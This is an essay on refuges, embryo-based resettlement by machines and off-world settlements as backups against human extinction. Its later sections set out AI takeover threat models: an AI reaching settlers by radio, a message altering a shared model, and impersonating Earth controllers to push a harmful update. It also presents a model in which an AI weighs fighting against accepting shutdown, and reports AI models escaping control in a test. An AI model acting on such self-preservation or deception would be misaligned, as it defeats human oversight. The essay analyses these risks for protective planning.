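Frozen human embryos could restart humanity after everyone had died only if machines carried the pregnancies and brought up the children. In *Embryo Space Colonisation to Overcome the Interstellar Time/Distance Bottleneck*, Crowl, Hunt and Hein (2012) proposed sending embryos to other stars instead of adults. They thought androids could act as parents if the machines could hold the children and talk to them fluently. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, the ship's AI would have to build a habitat from local materials and then raise the first generation to adulthood without human help.

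Edwards (2021), in *Android Noahs and embryo Arks*, applied the idea to disasters on Earth. Embryos would first replace some of the adults in a bunker. For the worst disasters, embryos and androids would replace all the adults, eventually aboard spacecraft that would wait in orbit and then repopulate the Earth.

### What the plan saves

A thousand embryos in a tank of liquid nitrogen would weigh less than one adult. Turyshev's 1,000 residents would need 30,000 tonnes of equipment, as well as air, water and food from the day they arrive. Embryos could stay frozen for as long as the robots took to build the settlement, and if construction failed, no settlers would be stranded.

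Embryos also don't age, so the ship can travel slowly. The energy needed to accelerate each kilogram rises with the square of the speed, so a voyage of 4,000 years takes about a hundredth of the energy of one lasting 400. Crowl and colleagues thought that near-term solar sails, pushed by sunlight, might be enough. They doubted that frozen adults could survive such long voyages, because cosmic rays would damage their cells. The rays would damage embryos too, but a small tank of embryos is much easier to shield than a compartment large enough for frozen adults.

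Mars is only six to nine months away, so slow travel saves little. Sending embryos also only postpones the need for most of the equipment, because every child will need air, food and living space from birth. But the robots could start with 20 babies and build more space as the children grew.

### How long embryos keep

The longest-stored embryo to result in a birth dates from 1994. Guinness World Records' *The 30-year-old infant* gives its age as at least 31 years and 56 days, but this seems to include the pregnancy, so the embryo was probably frozen for about 30 and a half years. My Modern Met's *Baby Boy Breaks Records After Being Born From a 30-Year-Old Embryo* reports that two of the three embryos stored together were still viable and one led to the birth. At that rate, 100 births would take 300 embryos, but three embryos are far too few to establish a rate.

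Chemical reactions almost stop in embryos stored at −196°C, so radiation is the main long-term danger to them. *Effects of gravity, microgravity or microgravity simulation on early mouse embryogenesis* (Ruden and Rappolee, 2024) puts the dose that kills half of two-cell mouse embryos at 300 milligrays or more. Unshielded embryos on the Moon's surface would receive 300 milligrays in about two years and seven months.

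Frozen embryos may be more resistant to radiation. In 1984, British researchers exposed frozen mouse embryos to roughly 2,000 years' worth of background radiation, or about 2,000 milligrays, and found no clear harm. Under enough soil to meet Turyshev's target for residents, embryos would receive the equivalent of 300 milligrays in 30 years and 2,000 in 200 years. A salt mine on Earth would be safer than the Moon or Mars, since the rock overhead stops cosmic rays and salt contains little radioactive material.

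### What happens to embryos in orbit

The two main experiments with mouse embryos in orbit gave conflicting results on radiation damage. In 2016, Chinese researchers sent up 3,400 two-cell embryos on a satellite. Fewer than normal reached the blastocyst stage, just before an embryo implants in the womb, and their DNA had many breaks. The researchers produced similar damage on the ground with a low dose of radiation. Japanese researchers later thawed 720 embryos on the International Space Station, where the dose was about ten times higher, and found no such breaks.

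Many embryos in the Japanese experiment died, probably because the chemical that had protected them during freezing did not wash away properly in weightlessness. Bacteria also grew in every container. Neither experiment grew embryos beyond the blastocyst stage. Xinhua's *Mouse embryo experiment on China's space station sheds light on life development* (2026) reports that a further set of embryos returned to Earth in May, but that the researchers had not yet analysed them.

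In a ground experiment described in *Detrimental Effects of Microgravity on Mouse Preimplantation Development In Vitro*, Wakayama, Kawahara and colleagues (2009) fertilised mouse eggs and grew the embryos in a machine that imitates weightlessness by constantly turning them. After transfer to female mice, the embryos produced 75 healthy pups. But *A systematic review of microgravity on reproductive systems* reports that only 16 per cent of the transferred blastocysts led to live births, compared with 37 per cent of those grown normally. The turning itself stresses embryos, so real weightlessness may do less harm.

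A settlement could keep its embryos frozen until they landed so that they wouldn't develop in weightlessness, but the effects of low gravity on a whole pregnancy would still be unknown. One of Edwards's orbiting spacecraft would have to either rotate to simulate gravity or bring its embryos down before thawing them.

### The missing half of pregnancy

*Considering the Developing Entity in an Artificial Womb as a Patient* distinguishes partial ectogenesis, in which a fetus spends part of its development outside a human womb, from total ectogenesis, which lasts from embryo to birth. Current prototypes are designed only for the partial kind, for babies born after 22 to 25 weeks of pregnancy. The fetus floats in a bag of warm fluid while tubes in its umbilical cord carry blood to a device that adds oxygen and removes carbon dioxide, so its lungs don't have to breathe air too soon.

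Doctors count pregnancy from the mother's last period, about two weeks before fertilisation. Counted from fertilisation instead, the available technology covers these stages:

| Weeks after fertilisation | What can replace the womb in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | A laboratory dish |
| 2 to 20 | Nothing |
| 20 to 23 | Incubators, with many deaths and disabilities; artificial wombs in animal tests |
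| 23 to 38 | Incubators, with better results the later the birth |

The gap of 18 weeks is nearly half of a pregnancy. Part of it exists because many countries forbid researchers to grow human embryos for more than 14 days. Animal research, which those rules do not restrict, has not closed the gap either. *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation* reports that researchers have grown mouse embryos outside the womb from day 5 to day 11 of a pregnancy that lasts about 20 days. By then, the embryos were too large for oxygen to soak in from outside, and they had no working placenta to supply it through the blood. Human fetuses in this gap are also too small and fragile for the tubes in current artificial wombs.

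Researchers in Philadelphia have used late-stage devices to keep fetal lambs alive for up to four weeks. A team in Barcelona has regularly kept fetal sheep alive for 14 days, and for up to 21, according to Europa Press' *Desarrollan una placenta artificial donde los fetos prematuros pueden sobrevivir 21 días* (2026). One of its sheep, Gaia, was still alive more than a year later, and tests of her brain development were normal.

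The Barcelona team hopes for a first human test in two or three years (Onda Cero, *Así funciona la placenta artificial que busca evitar secuelas en prematuros extremos*, 2026). Matt Kemp, who leads an Australian project, thinks clinical use is at least 10 to 15 years away (Xinhua, *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies*, 2026). They could both be right, because a first test comes years before routine use. These dates are little help in predicting when total ectogenesis might be possible. The Philadelphia team has stressed that its device is neither meant nor able to support development from conception (Scientific American, *Artificial Womb Trials in Humans Could Start Soon*).

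In August 2025, many news sites reported that a Chinese company, Kaiwa Technology, would soon sell, for less than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), a humanoid robot that could carry a baby to term. No evidence of a working robot has appeared. The reports said the company's founder had a doctorate from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, but the university replied that nobody of that name had earned one there and that it had done no research on such robots.

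### What a machine parent would have to supply

Nobody is known to have raised a child by machine, and the physical work alone would be demanding. Twenty newborns together need about 200 feeds a day, which at half an hour each would keep four robots busy day and night. If the babies averaged six feeds a day each over the first year, they would need about 44,000 feeds, and robots that made one dangerous mistake in 10,000 feeds would endanger a baby about four times. The robots would also have to supply the gut bacteria that babies normally pick up from their mothers and other people.

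Evidence from Romanian orphanages shows that food and shelter are not enough for normal mental development. In the early 2000s, researchers took 136 young children living in institutions and randomly assigned half of them to foster families. At three and a half, the children assigned to stay in institutions scored an average of 77 on tests of mental development, compared with 86 for the fostered children and 103 for local children who had always lived with their families. Children fostered before 18 months averaged 94, while those fostered after 30 months averaged 80. A serious flaw in a machine parent might therefore cause some lasting damage unless it were corrected within a year or two.

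Staff in the Romanian orphanages worked changing shifts, and each was responsible for a dozen or more children. Robots could do better, because each child could have the same attentive carer every day. The Romanian evidence shows that a robot would have to respond to each child as an individual, but it doesn't show that children would fail to thrive with a robot that did. No one knows whether a baby would form a normal attachment to one.

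Experiments on monkeys in the 1950s and 1960s suggest that touch and company both matter. The psychologist Harry Harlow found that infant monkeys clung to a cloth dummy rather than a wire one that gave milk. Monkeys raised with only dummies grew up socially abnormal, and many of the females later neglected or attacked their own young. Infants that also played with other young monkeys every day did much better. Raising children in groups would help, but the first generation would still have to become parents without having seen a human parent.

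Children seem to need a responsive partner to learn language. In a 2003 experiment, nine-month-old American babies learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after 12 sessions with a live speaker, but learned nothing from recordings of the same material. In a later experiment, two-year-olds learned new verbs over live video about as well as in person, but not from a video that could not respond to them. AI systems can already hold a conversation, so teaching language may be the easiest part of the job, although the responsive partners in both experiments were human.

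*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* also considers deaf children in Nicaragua who created their own sign language in the 1970s. Their case shows that children can invent a language, but because they had hearing families and teachers, it is little help in judging whether children can grow up without adults. The paper cites the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall's prediction that infants left without any adult contact would develop abnormally and die out.

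### Consent and experiments on children

No child agrees to be born, so the lack of consent cannot by itself rule out raising people from stored embryos. Parents make choices for their children too, but they know roughly what a childhood with human parents is like. The planners would be choosing a childhood with machines as parents, which nobody has ever had, in a place the children could not leave.

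One reply draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. These particular children would otherwise never live, so being born does not make them worse off unless their lives are so bad that never existing would have been better. Many philosophers still think it wrong to create someone in bad conditions when better ones are available. That objection is strong if adults could go along to raise the children, but weaker if everyone else is dead. In that case, though, anyone who gives no weight to merely possible people would see no reason to thaw the embryos.

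It would also be hard to test the plan ethically. In September 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration asked its advisers about the design and ethics of the first human trials of artificial wombs. Those trials would involve extremely premature babies, who are already in great danger and might benefit. Testing the plan would mean putting healthy embryos that women could carry into experimental machines and separating healthy babies from their parents, with no benefit to the children.

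Researchers could test nearly every part of the plan gradually, by using artificial wombs at slightly earlier stages of pregnancy as results improved and letting robots help human parents with more and more of the work. But no acceptable experiment could raise children without adults, so that part would have to be tried for the first time in a real emergency.

The planners would also choose what the children believe. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* asks whether it would be right to imprint religious or libertarian values on them, and notes that ordinary parents and teachers pass on values too. But ordinary children meet people who disagree with their parents, while the children in the settlement would all have the same teacher. The settlement's children might also face pressure to have children of their own for the sake of the species. Thawing more embryos would reduce that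 pressure if the artificial wombs still worked.

### Decades without supervision

Suppose robots spend four years building the habitat and then thaw 20 embryos a year for three years. The oldest children would turn 18 about 23 years after construction began, and the youngest two years later. To have a 99 per cent chance of getting through those 25 years, the whole system could suffer a fatal failure no more than about once in 2,500 years on average.

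The AI would have to act as doctor, engineer, teacher and parent while raising the children. It would have to handle illnesses and breakdowns that its designers had not foreseen, and decide when to restrain a child and when to let teenagers take over the life support. Any flaw in the androids' shared software could harm every child at once.

People on Earth could supervise such a nursery on Mars by radio, but they would die in the disaster the plan is meant to insure against. The children could not take over as supervisors, because they would have learned everything they knew about how an AI should behave from the AI itself. If the embryos were stored until a catastrophe, a system would also have to decide when everyone else had died. A false alarm could cause children to be born without parents while people who could have raised them were still alive. The plan therefore depends on a highly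 capable AI that can be trusted without any human check, and every kind of refuge raises the question of whether anyone could build one.

Edwards's first step, adding embryos to a refuge that already has adults, avoids most of these problems. If 25 women each had three children from unrelated embryos, they would add 75 people to the next generation. At the one-in-three success rate of the 1994 embryos, this would take 225 embryos. The refuge would need a freezer, a fertility clinic's equipment and someone trained to use it, and the women would have to agree.

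## Would a refuge protect anyone from AI itself?

Over lunch at SpaceX's factory in 2012, Elon Musk told Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that he wanted to reach Mars so that humanity would have a backup planet. Hassabis asked what would happen if AI was what went wrong. In his own account, reproduced in Fanatical Futurist (2025), he told Musk that being on Mars wouldn't help because an AI could easily get there too, "through our communication systems or whatever it was".

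Musk had been thinking of world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Time's *The Control Key* (2023) reports that he fell silent for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. In the New York Times version, which Gizmodo quotes, Hassabis said the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them.

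The investor Peter Thiel tells the story differently. According to UnHerd (2025), he says Musk stopped believing in Mars in 2024 and concluded, "There's nowhere to go." Thiel was talking mainly about Mars as an escape from American politics, and SpaceX still plans a city there, so his story is weak evidence that Musk has accepted the objection.

Hassabis's objection depends on three claims about a hostile superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human:

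- It would want to remove the survivors, or would kill them by using the land, sunlight or materials they need.
- It could reach them by signal or by ship.
- It could do this faster than they could build defences.

If all three claims are true, a refuge can only delay extinction. Beckstead, Turchin and Green accept roughly this conclusion, but some of the claims are much easier to defend than others.

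### Why would an AI bother with a few survivors?

Many forecasters doubt that an AI would kill everyone. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* describes a common argument from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity. The argument is that some people already live in remote, harsh places where they could survive a nuclear or biological attack, and that an AI might not hunt them down because they would pose no threat, at least until they started to rebuild civilisation.

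That exception is a problem for a refuge, because it is meant to help people rebuild. It would contain engineers, a technical library and perhaps computers, and its residents might one day build a rival AI. An isolated people who hunt and fish would pose much less of a threat to a superintelligence. After an AI takeover, a refuge would therefore be a target because of the same expertise and equipment that make it valuable after a pandemic.

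Survivors could also die as a side effect of an AI's activity. *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI* argues that living things would have little chance of competing with machines for sunlight and atoms. Waste heat could be enough to kill the survivors. Suppose an AI's industry started with the 20 terawatts humanity uses today and doubled its energy use every year, about as fast as Binder thinks an automated economy could grow. If the energy came from reactors, after ten years the waste heat would equal a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and would warm the planet by roughly 11°C. Four more years of doubling would take the average temperature past the boiling point of water.

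If an AI's industry heated the Earth until the oceans boiled, a bunker couldn't survive, because it has to release its own heat into the rock or water around it. But machines also need cooling, so an AI would have a good reason to move its industry into space long before then.

### Would room to expand make conflict less likely?

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that people who expect an AI to fight for control of the Earth have overlooked the possibility that it could expand into space instead. Machines don't need air or mild weather, and there is far more energy and material beyond the Earth than on it. An AI that wanted those resources could cooperate with people while it built its own industry elsewhere.

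Potapov starts from a model by Saklakov in which people might shut the AI down in any year. The AI can obey and accept that risk, or fight once to end it. Suppose the AI gains one unit of value for each year it runs and loses C units by fighting, p is the yearly chance of a shutdown, and γ is how much the AI values next year's unit compared with this year's. In a simple version of the model, obeying is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) and fighting is worth 1/(1 − γ) − C.

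If γ is 0.99 and p is 1 per cent, obeying is worth about 50 to the AI and freedom is worth 100, so the AI does better by fighting if it would lose less than 50 in the fight. Now suppose the AI could also escape the risk of shutdown peacefully, by cooperating for 20 years while it built independent industry in space. Cooperating would be worth about 84, so the AI would do better by fighting only if it would lose less than 16.

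The effect is much weaker if people are frightened. With a 5 per cent yearly chance of shutdown, the AI does better by fighting if it would lose less than 83 in the fight without the peaceful route, or less than 59 with it. Potapov makes the argument in words, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they fit his warning that the peaceful route works only if people cooperate too. He concedes that neither side could easily prove its good intentions.

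It is harder to say what would happen once the AI no longer needed the Earth. Potapov expects that it would have lost its main reasons for conflict by then, because people could no longer shut it down and it would have plenty of resources. But it would also have less to lose from a war on Earth, which would no longer interrupt its supplies. He accepts that the outcome would then depend on whether the AI's aims were compatible with human welfare.

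The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI with even a slight preference for keeping people alive would lose little by leaving them the planet. An AI with no such preference could expand into space and use up the Earth at the same time, starting with the Earth because it is closest. Potapov's argument gives a reason to expect less conflict early on, but it can't show that an indifferent AI would spare anyone in the end.

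The argument is also weaker for Mars than for the Earth, because if an AI left the Earth alone for better places, people living in those places would be the first in its way. Potapov's own example of a home for machine industry is Mars, which has carbon, hydrogen and oxygen in its air and ice, and probably nuclear fuel in its rocks. On the Moon, machines and settlers would compete for the same polar ice and sunlit ridges.

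Companies already plan to move AI into space. Musk predicts that orbit will hold more AI capacity than the Earth within five years (Ma, 2026, *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*). *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that if a civilisation had industry that runs itself, its failure to send out at least quiet probes, archives or seed factories would be hard to explain. Another researcher, Popov, claims that a fully rational AI would stay at home because space travel mainly serves human prestige. The paper replies that what is rational depends on an AI's goals, and that many goals would favour expansion.

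### Could it reach them before they could defend themselves?

A signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, according to Fortune (2017). In 2024 a NASA laser experiment sent data to Earth at 25 megabits a second from about 225 million kilometres away. At that speed, it would take about five days to send a compressed, 1.4-terabyte copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that a settlement could run on a few servers. A hostile AI might be larger, and it could run on Mars only if the settlers had enough computers, but they would have enough if they used AI for most of their work.

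The hostile AI might not need to send a copy of itself if the settlers already used the same model, because a short message could be enough to change that model's behaviour. The AI could also deceive the settlers, for example by posing as their controllers on Earth and telling them to install an urgent software fix.

Settlers could prevent this by switching off their receivers, and a group that moved to Mars out of fear of AI might well do so. They would then have to manage without software updates, medical advice or warnings from Earth. They would have to switch off before the first harmful message arrived, when nothing might seem wrong. They would also have to stop anyone from listening in secret, which even the strictest dictatorships of the twentieth century failed to do with foreign radio.

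Experience with isolating AI systems on Earth is not encouraging. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test (The News International, *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis*, 2026). A settlement with its receivers off would be much better isolated than those models were, but the case shows that a barrier shouldn't be considered secure until someone has tried hard to get through it.

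Attacking by ship would be slower. A newly hostile AI might have to wait two years for a launch window before the journey began, and it would have only the rockets people had already built. Hassabis's objection is weakest here, because the settlers could have a few years before an attack reached them.

The settlers could do little with the time. The world's steelworks take less than ten minutes to produce steel weighing as much as all the equipment in Turyshev's settlement. An AI that had taken over the Earth's factories intact could build far more missiles than the settlers could stop. If the settlers used a powerful AI of their own to catch up, they would have to be sure it was on their side.

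A submarine would be harder for a hostile AI to find than an off-world settlement, but easier to reach. The AI could read the submarine's design documents and supply records, and could wait for it to surface.

### What if the settlement runs on the same AI?

A settlement could also be brought down by its own robots. In the plan Zimmerman describes, SpaceX would not install a highly capable AI in every robot. Jim Cantrell, a member of the company's founding team, instead expects "centralized compute" from a constellation of 100,000 satellites serving AI-powered devices on Earth and the Moon. If lunar robots depended on those satellites, a fault or a takeover in Earth orbit could stop all the robots or turn them against the residents.

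Suppliers of off-world settlements and AI may overlap as well. SpaceX builds the rockets, runs Starlink and develops its own AI, so a settlement it built would probably run on that AI. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (IBTimes UK, 2026). *Elon Musk's Tortured AI Logic Stuns Critics* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in August Musk warned employees of the coding company Cursor that AI is uncontrollable while urging SpaceX to catch up with its rivals.

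Turyshev's remedy is control systems of different designs. Suppose an attack has a 10 per cent chance of defeating each of three systems. If the systems are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 per cent. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that the attack exploits something they share, such as the make of processor, the chance of losing all three rises to about 2.1 per cent, roughly twenty times as high. Independence would be hard to achieve because developers train most large models on much of the same text and run them on chips from a few companies.

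Settlers could also refuse all software updates after leaving Earth. That would protect them from an AI that later went wrong on Earth, but not from a flaw already in their own software. They would also miss any fixes Earth's engineers made for ordinary bugs.

The most reliable protection would be to leave advanced AI behind, but then people would have to do its work. By Salotti's method, the minimum number of settlers would rise from as few as 18 back to 93. Radiation would also limit their work outdoors. If Turyshev's 1,000 residents included 750 of working age, each allowed outside for 272 hours a year, they could do the outdoor work of only about 102 full-time workers. That would have to be enough to look after nine hectares of radiators, the power plant and the mines.

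A refuge could compromise by keeping simple automation and giving up only the systems that can make plans. A controller that opens a valve when the pressure drops has no aims of its own. People could also drive the outdoor machines by remote control from under the shielding. This would solve most of the radiation problem, but it would save little labour because each machine would need a driver, and it would not replace the missing surgeons and chip engineers.

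A refuge on Earth has a clear advantage because it doesn't need advanced AI. Crews have run nuclear submarines without it for decades, and people in a bunker with stored food could do without it too. An off-world settlement would be further from a hostile AI on Earth, but it would depend more on AI to keep its people alive.

### Which AI disasters could people survive?

Most of the objection concerns an AI that is hostile or indifferent to people. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks this focus is a mistake. He argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give its users, because it would make dangerous technologies easier to create. In his view, many people who find a rogue AI implausible wrongly conclude that AI poses no existential risk.

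Nielsen's distinction matters a great deal for refuges. A group that used AI to design a deadly germ might kill nearly everyone, but the germ would not search for survivors or plan a second attack. The table sorts the main kinds of AI disaster by whether a refuge or settlement could help, assuming that the refuge is already occupied and sealed and that the settlement is self-sufficient.

| Disaster | Refuge on Earth | Settlement on the Moon or Mars |
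|---|---|---|
| People use AI to make and release a deadly germ | Good chance | Good chance |
| AI-controlled weapons start a nuclear war | Good chance, though many people outside would probably survive too | Good chance unless the war spreads into space |
| AI systems that run power, transport and payments collapse | Good chance, with survivors outside | Depends on whether it uses the same systems |
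| An AI kills most people but can't maintain its own machines | Fair chance of outlasting it | Fair chance if its own AI is separate |
| An AI takes over and ignores the survivors | Only until its industry ruins the surface | Only until its industry arrives |
| A superintelligence hunts the survivors | Almost none | Almost none |
| People stay alive but permanently lose control to AI | No help | Little help unless it can stay independent |

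In the first three cases, the danger eventually fades, so a refuge only has to outlast it. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) expects rival groups to use AI as a weapon well before it becomes superintelligent, and warns that its fast decisions could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. He also suggests that a superintelligence might kill its makers with a highly infectious virus. People in a sealed refuge might survive the virus, but the superintelligence would still be there when they came out.

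A refuge could do most against a rogue AI in the fourth case. Garrett thinks AI may need its makers to survive, although a superintelligence probably would not. Today's AI certainly depends on people, because there are far too few humanoid robots to mine coal, repair power lines and make chips. If an AI killed nearly everyone now, most power stations would stop within weeks. Solar panels could keep some computers running for years, but a submarine with five years' supplies would have a reasonable chance of outlasting most of the AI's machines. A cleverer AI would foresee the problem and wait until it had enough robots, so this protection weakens as robots spread.

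The last case may be the one that Musk considers most likely. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he predicts that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that humans will no longer be in control in ten. He also expects an "age of amazing abundance", so he is not describing an extinction. If he is right and humans can never regain control, the loss could still destroy humanity's prospects. As with a permanent dictatorship, a refuge would be useless because the danger would never pass and the residents could never come out to rebuild.

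### The case for living on several planets

Musk still thinks distance offers some protection, and in July 2026 he claimed that Mars could shield people from a rogue AI. Миронов reports that the archives Musk proposed in December are meant partly for the same danger. His case for Mars is reasonable for the disasters in the first four rows of the table, provided that the settlement is independent. But by his own dates, people would lose control of AI about ten years before his city on Mars was finished.

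Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, makes the fullest argument that settling several planets would lower the threat from AI. He sees three benefits. One disaster would be less likely to destroy every settlement. If an AI turned against people on one planet, people elsewhere could learn from the failure. And researchers could test advanced AI at distant outposts without risking everyone.

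Separate settlements would help most against an AI that failed in a limited way, for example by wrecking the life support of one city, because the others could then find the cause and remove it from their own systems. But an AI that tried to spread could attack the other settlements over the same radio link they used for warnings. A hostile AI would also try to hide its failure for as long as possible, so the other settlements would have nothing to learn from.

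A distant laboratory has a similar weakness. A test site on the Moon would keep dangerous robots away from the Earth, but researchers would need a data link to get the results. The safest design would send only a few simple measurements, which would make the tests less useful. If the outpost also housed families, the tests would expose the people meant to be humanity's backup to dangerous AI.

Garrett supports his view by pointing to the lack of detected signals from other civilisations. He suggests that civilisations tend to develop superintelligence before they can live securely on several planets, and so last only 100 to 200 years after they begin to broadcast. On optimistic assumptions about how often life and intelligence arise, a new broadcasting civilisation appears in the galaxy about once every 100 years. Only one or two would then be broadcasting at any time, which would explain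 why astronomers have detected none.

This is weak evidence about AI. Garrett notes that biologists think life and intelligence could be many orders of magnitude rarer than he assumes, and in that case the sky would be silent even if AI were harmless. His explanation also has a gap, because an AI that destroyed its makers might survive them. He says a machine civilisation would be especially well adapted to exploring space, so if such machines were common, astronomers might expect to see signs of them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* suggests that the machines could be expanding too quietly to notice.

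Garrett's remark about machines also counts against his hope for settlements, because whatever makes space easier for machines than for people would make it easier for a hostile AI to follow settlers there. He acknowledges the irony that AI is also likely to be a key tool in making humanity multiplanetary. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, reports Hassabis's prediction that advanced AI will let people begin colonizing the galaxy in about 2030. That prediction is compatible with his point about Mars, since an AI able to take people there could also go without them.

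### Would machine successors count as a backup?

If machines can survive in space more easily than people, perhaps they could carry on in humanity's place. Musk used to warn that humanity might be only a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence, like the small program that starts a computer's operating system. In October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he suggested that playing this role could count as success if it spread superintelligence beyond the Earth, though he still had concerns about AI safety.

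Machine successors would not be a backup against extinction in the ordinary sense, because all the humans would be dead. A supporter might answer that consciousness is what needs to survive, and Time describes preserving it as Musk's original reason for going to Mars. By that standard, the machines would be a backup only if they were conscious, and nobody knows how to tell whether they would be.

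Supporters could also point out that a human settlement would change humanity too. Nautilus argues that natural selection would work differently on Mars, so settlers would in effect create "a new version of ourselves". But settlers would keep a continuity with humanity that an AI that had killed its makers would not. Martian children would still have human parents, who would pass on at least some of what they cared about, and the change would take many generations, during which people could object to it.

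Someone who cares about future lives of any kind might accept machines as a partial backup for humanity if people had deliberately chosen them as heirs and the machines shared human values and could live well. Someone who cares specifically about human beings would not, unless the machines also kept human embryos or a living human community. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* describes machines whose goals would include preserving life and knowledge, and such machines might preserve embryos or a community. A misaligned AI might not, so anyone hoping for worthy successors has as much reason to make AI safe as someone who only wants people to survive.

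## How much existential risk could refuges and settlements remove?

How much extinction risk a backup removes depends on how likely each kind of catastrophe is and how likely the backup is to survive it. The catastrophe probabilities are judgements and the survival chances are closer to guesses, but multiplying them shows which disagreements affect the estimate most.

### Estimates by cause

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120. He put AI at 1 in 10 and engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that he put nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each, and other environmental damage at a similar level. He put all natural disasters together at 1 in 10,000, unforeseen human-made dangers at 1 in 30, and various others at 1 in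 50. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers show only "the right order of magnitude".

The forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were much less worried. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament brought together experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent from all causes and 0.38 per cent from AI. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3 per cent.

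The superforecasters disagreed with Ord most about engineered pandemics, putting the chance of extinction from that cause at 0.01 per cent, more than 300 times lower than his figure. Part of the gap arises because Ord included permanent ruin as well as extinction and looked 20 years further ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both experts and superforecasters thought biological dangers less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause extinction.

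Forecasters in the tournament last updated their AI figures on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters who responded raised their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent when they were asked to assume that AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. Their original estimate was therefore low partly because they expected such AI to arrive late or not at all.

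In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. Rapid progress means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Experts attributed about 30 per cent of all catastrophic risk to AI in the slow case and 67 per cent in the rapid one.

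Most catastrophes of that size would leave many survivors. The superforecasters' 2022 figures imply that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54 and one engineered pandemic in 80. These ratios fit Beckstead's doubt that refuges would often hold the only survivors. By these figures, an AI catastrophe is also the most likely to kill everyone outside a refuge, but it is the kind a refuge is least able to withstand.

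### Multiplying risk by survival

The table below estimates how much risk a good backup would remove. It rests on these assumptions:

- The backup already exists, and its residents are inside when the catastrophe starts.
- The conditional survival figures are illustrative choices, not measurements. They include the chance of rebuilding afterwards.
- AI gets only 5 per cent because a superintelligence could pursue the survivors. A germ that someone made with AI's help counts as an engineered pandemic.
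- Every catastrophe in Ord's estimate is an extinction. This flatters the backup, which could do little about a permanent tyranny.
- For the superforecasters, "everything else" is their 1 per cent total minus the causes listed. Medians need not add up, so this row is especially rough.

| Cause | Ord's estimate, to 2120 | Superforecasters' estimate, to 2100 | Assumed conditional survival | Points removed, Ord | Points removed, superforecasters |
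|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.019 |
| Engineered pandemic | 3.3% | 0.01% | 60% | 2.0 | 0.006 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 60% | 0.06 | 0.044 |
| Climate change and other environmental damage | 0.2% | In the last row | 50% | 0.10 | In the last row |
| Natural pandemic | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 60% | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Other natural disasters | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 80% | 0.008 | 0.003 |
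| Everything else, including the unforeseen | 5.3% | 0.53% | 20% | 1.07 | 0.106 |
| Total | About 17% | 1% | | 3.7 | 0.18 |

(Ord's separate causes add up to 19 per cent because he rounded them and more than one could happen.)

The same backup removes twenty times as much risk under Ord's estimates as under the superforecasters'. In Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics account for less than a fifth of the risk but more than half of the reduction, while AI accounts for more than half of the risk and about an eighth of the reduction. Replacing only his pandemic estimate with the superforecasters' lowers the total reduction from 3.7 percentage points to 1.7.

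The total also depends on the assumed survival figure for AI. On Ord's figures, the total would rise to 5.2 points if people could survive 20 per cent of AI catastrophes, and fall to 3.2 if they could survive none.

To isolate the effect of AI's share of the risk, suppose the total risk is 10 per cent, all of it from AI and engineered pandemics. If AI's share is 30 per cent, the 2026 panel's estimate for catastrophes under slow AI progress, the backup removes about 4.4 percentage points. If the share is 67 per cent, the estimate under rapid progress, it removes 2.3. Faster AI progress therefore makes a backup less effective against a given amount of risk, though faster progress could also raise the total risk.

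The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, even if a refuge saved 1,000 people who later repopulated the Earth. The forecasters' figures may therefore include some cases in which humanity would recover anyway and a new refuge would add nothing.

### Would it be ready in time?

The table gives the backup full credit from the first day. Turyshev corrects for construction time with the formula

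Δp = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) q(t) dt

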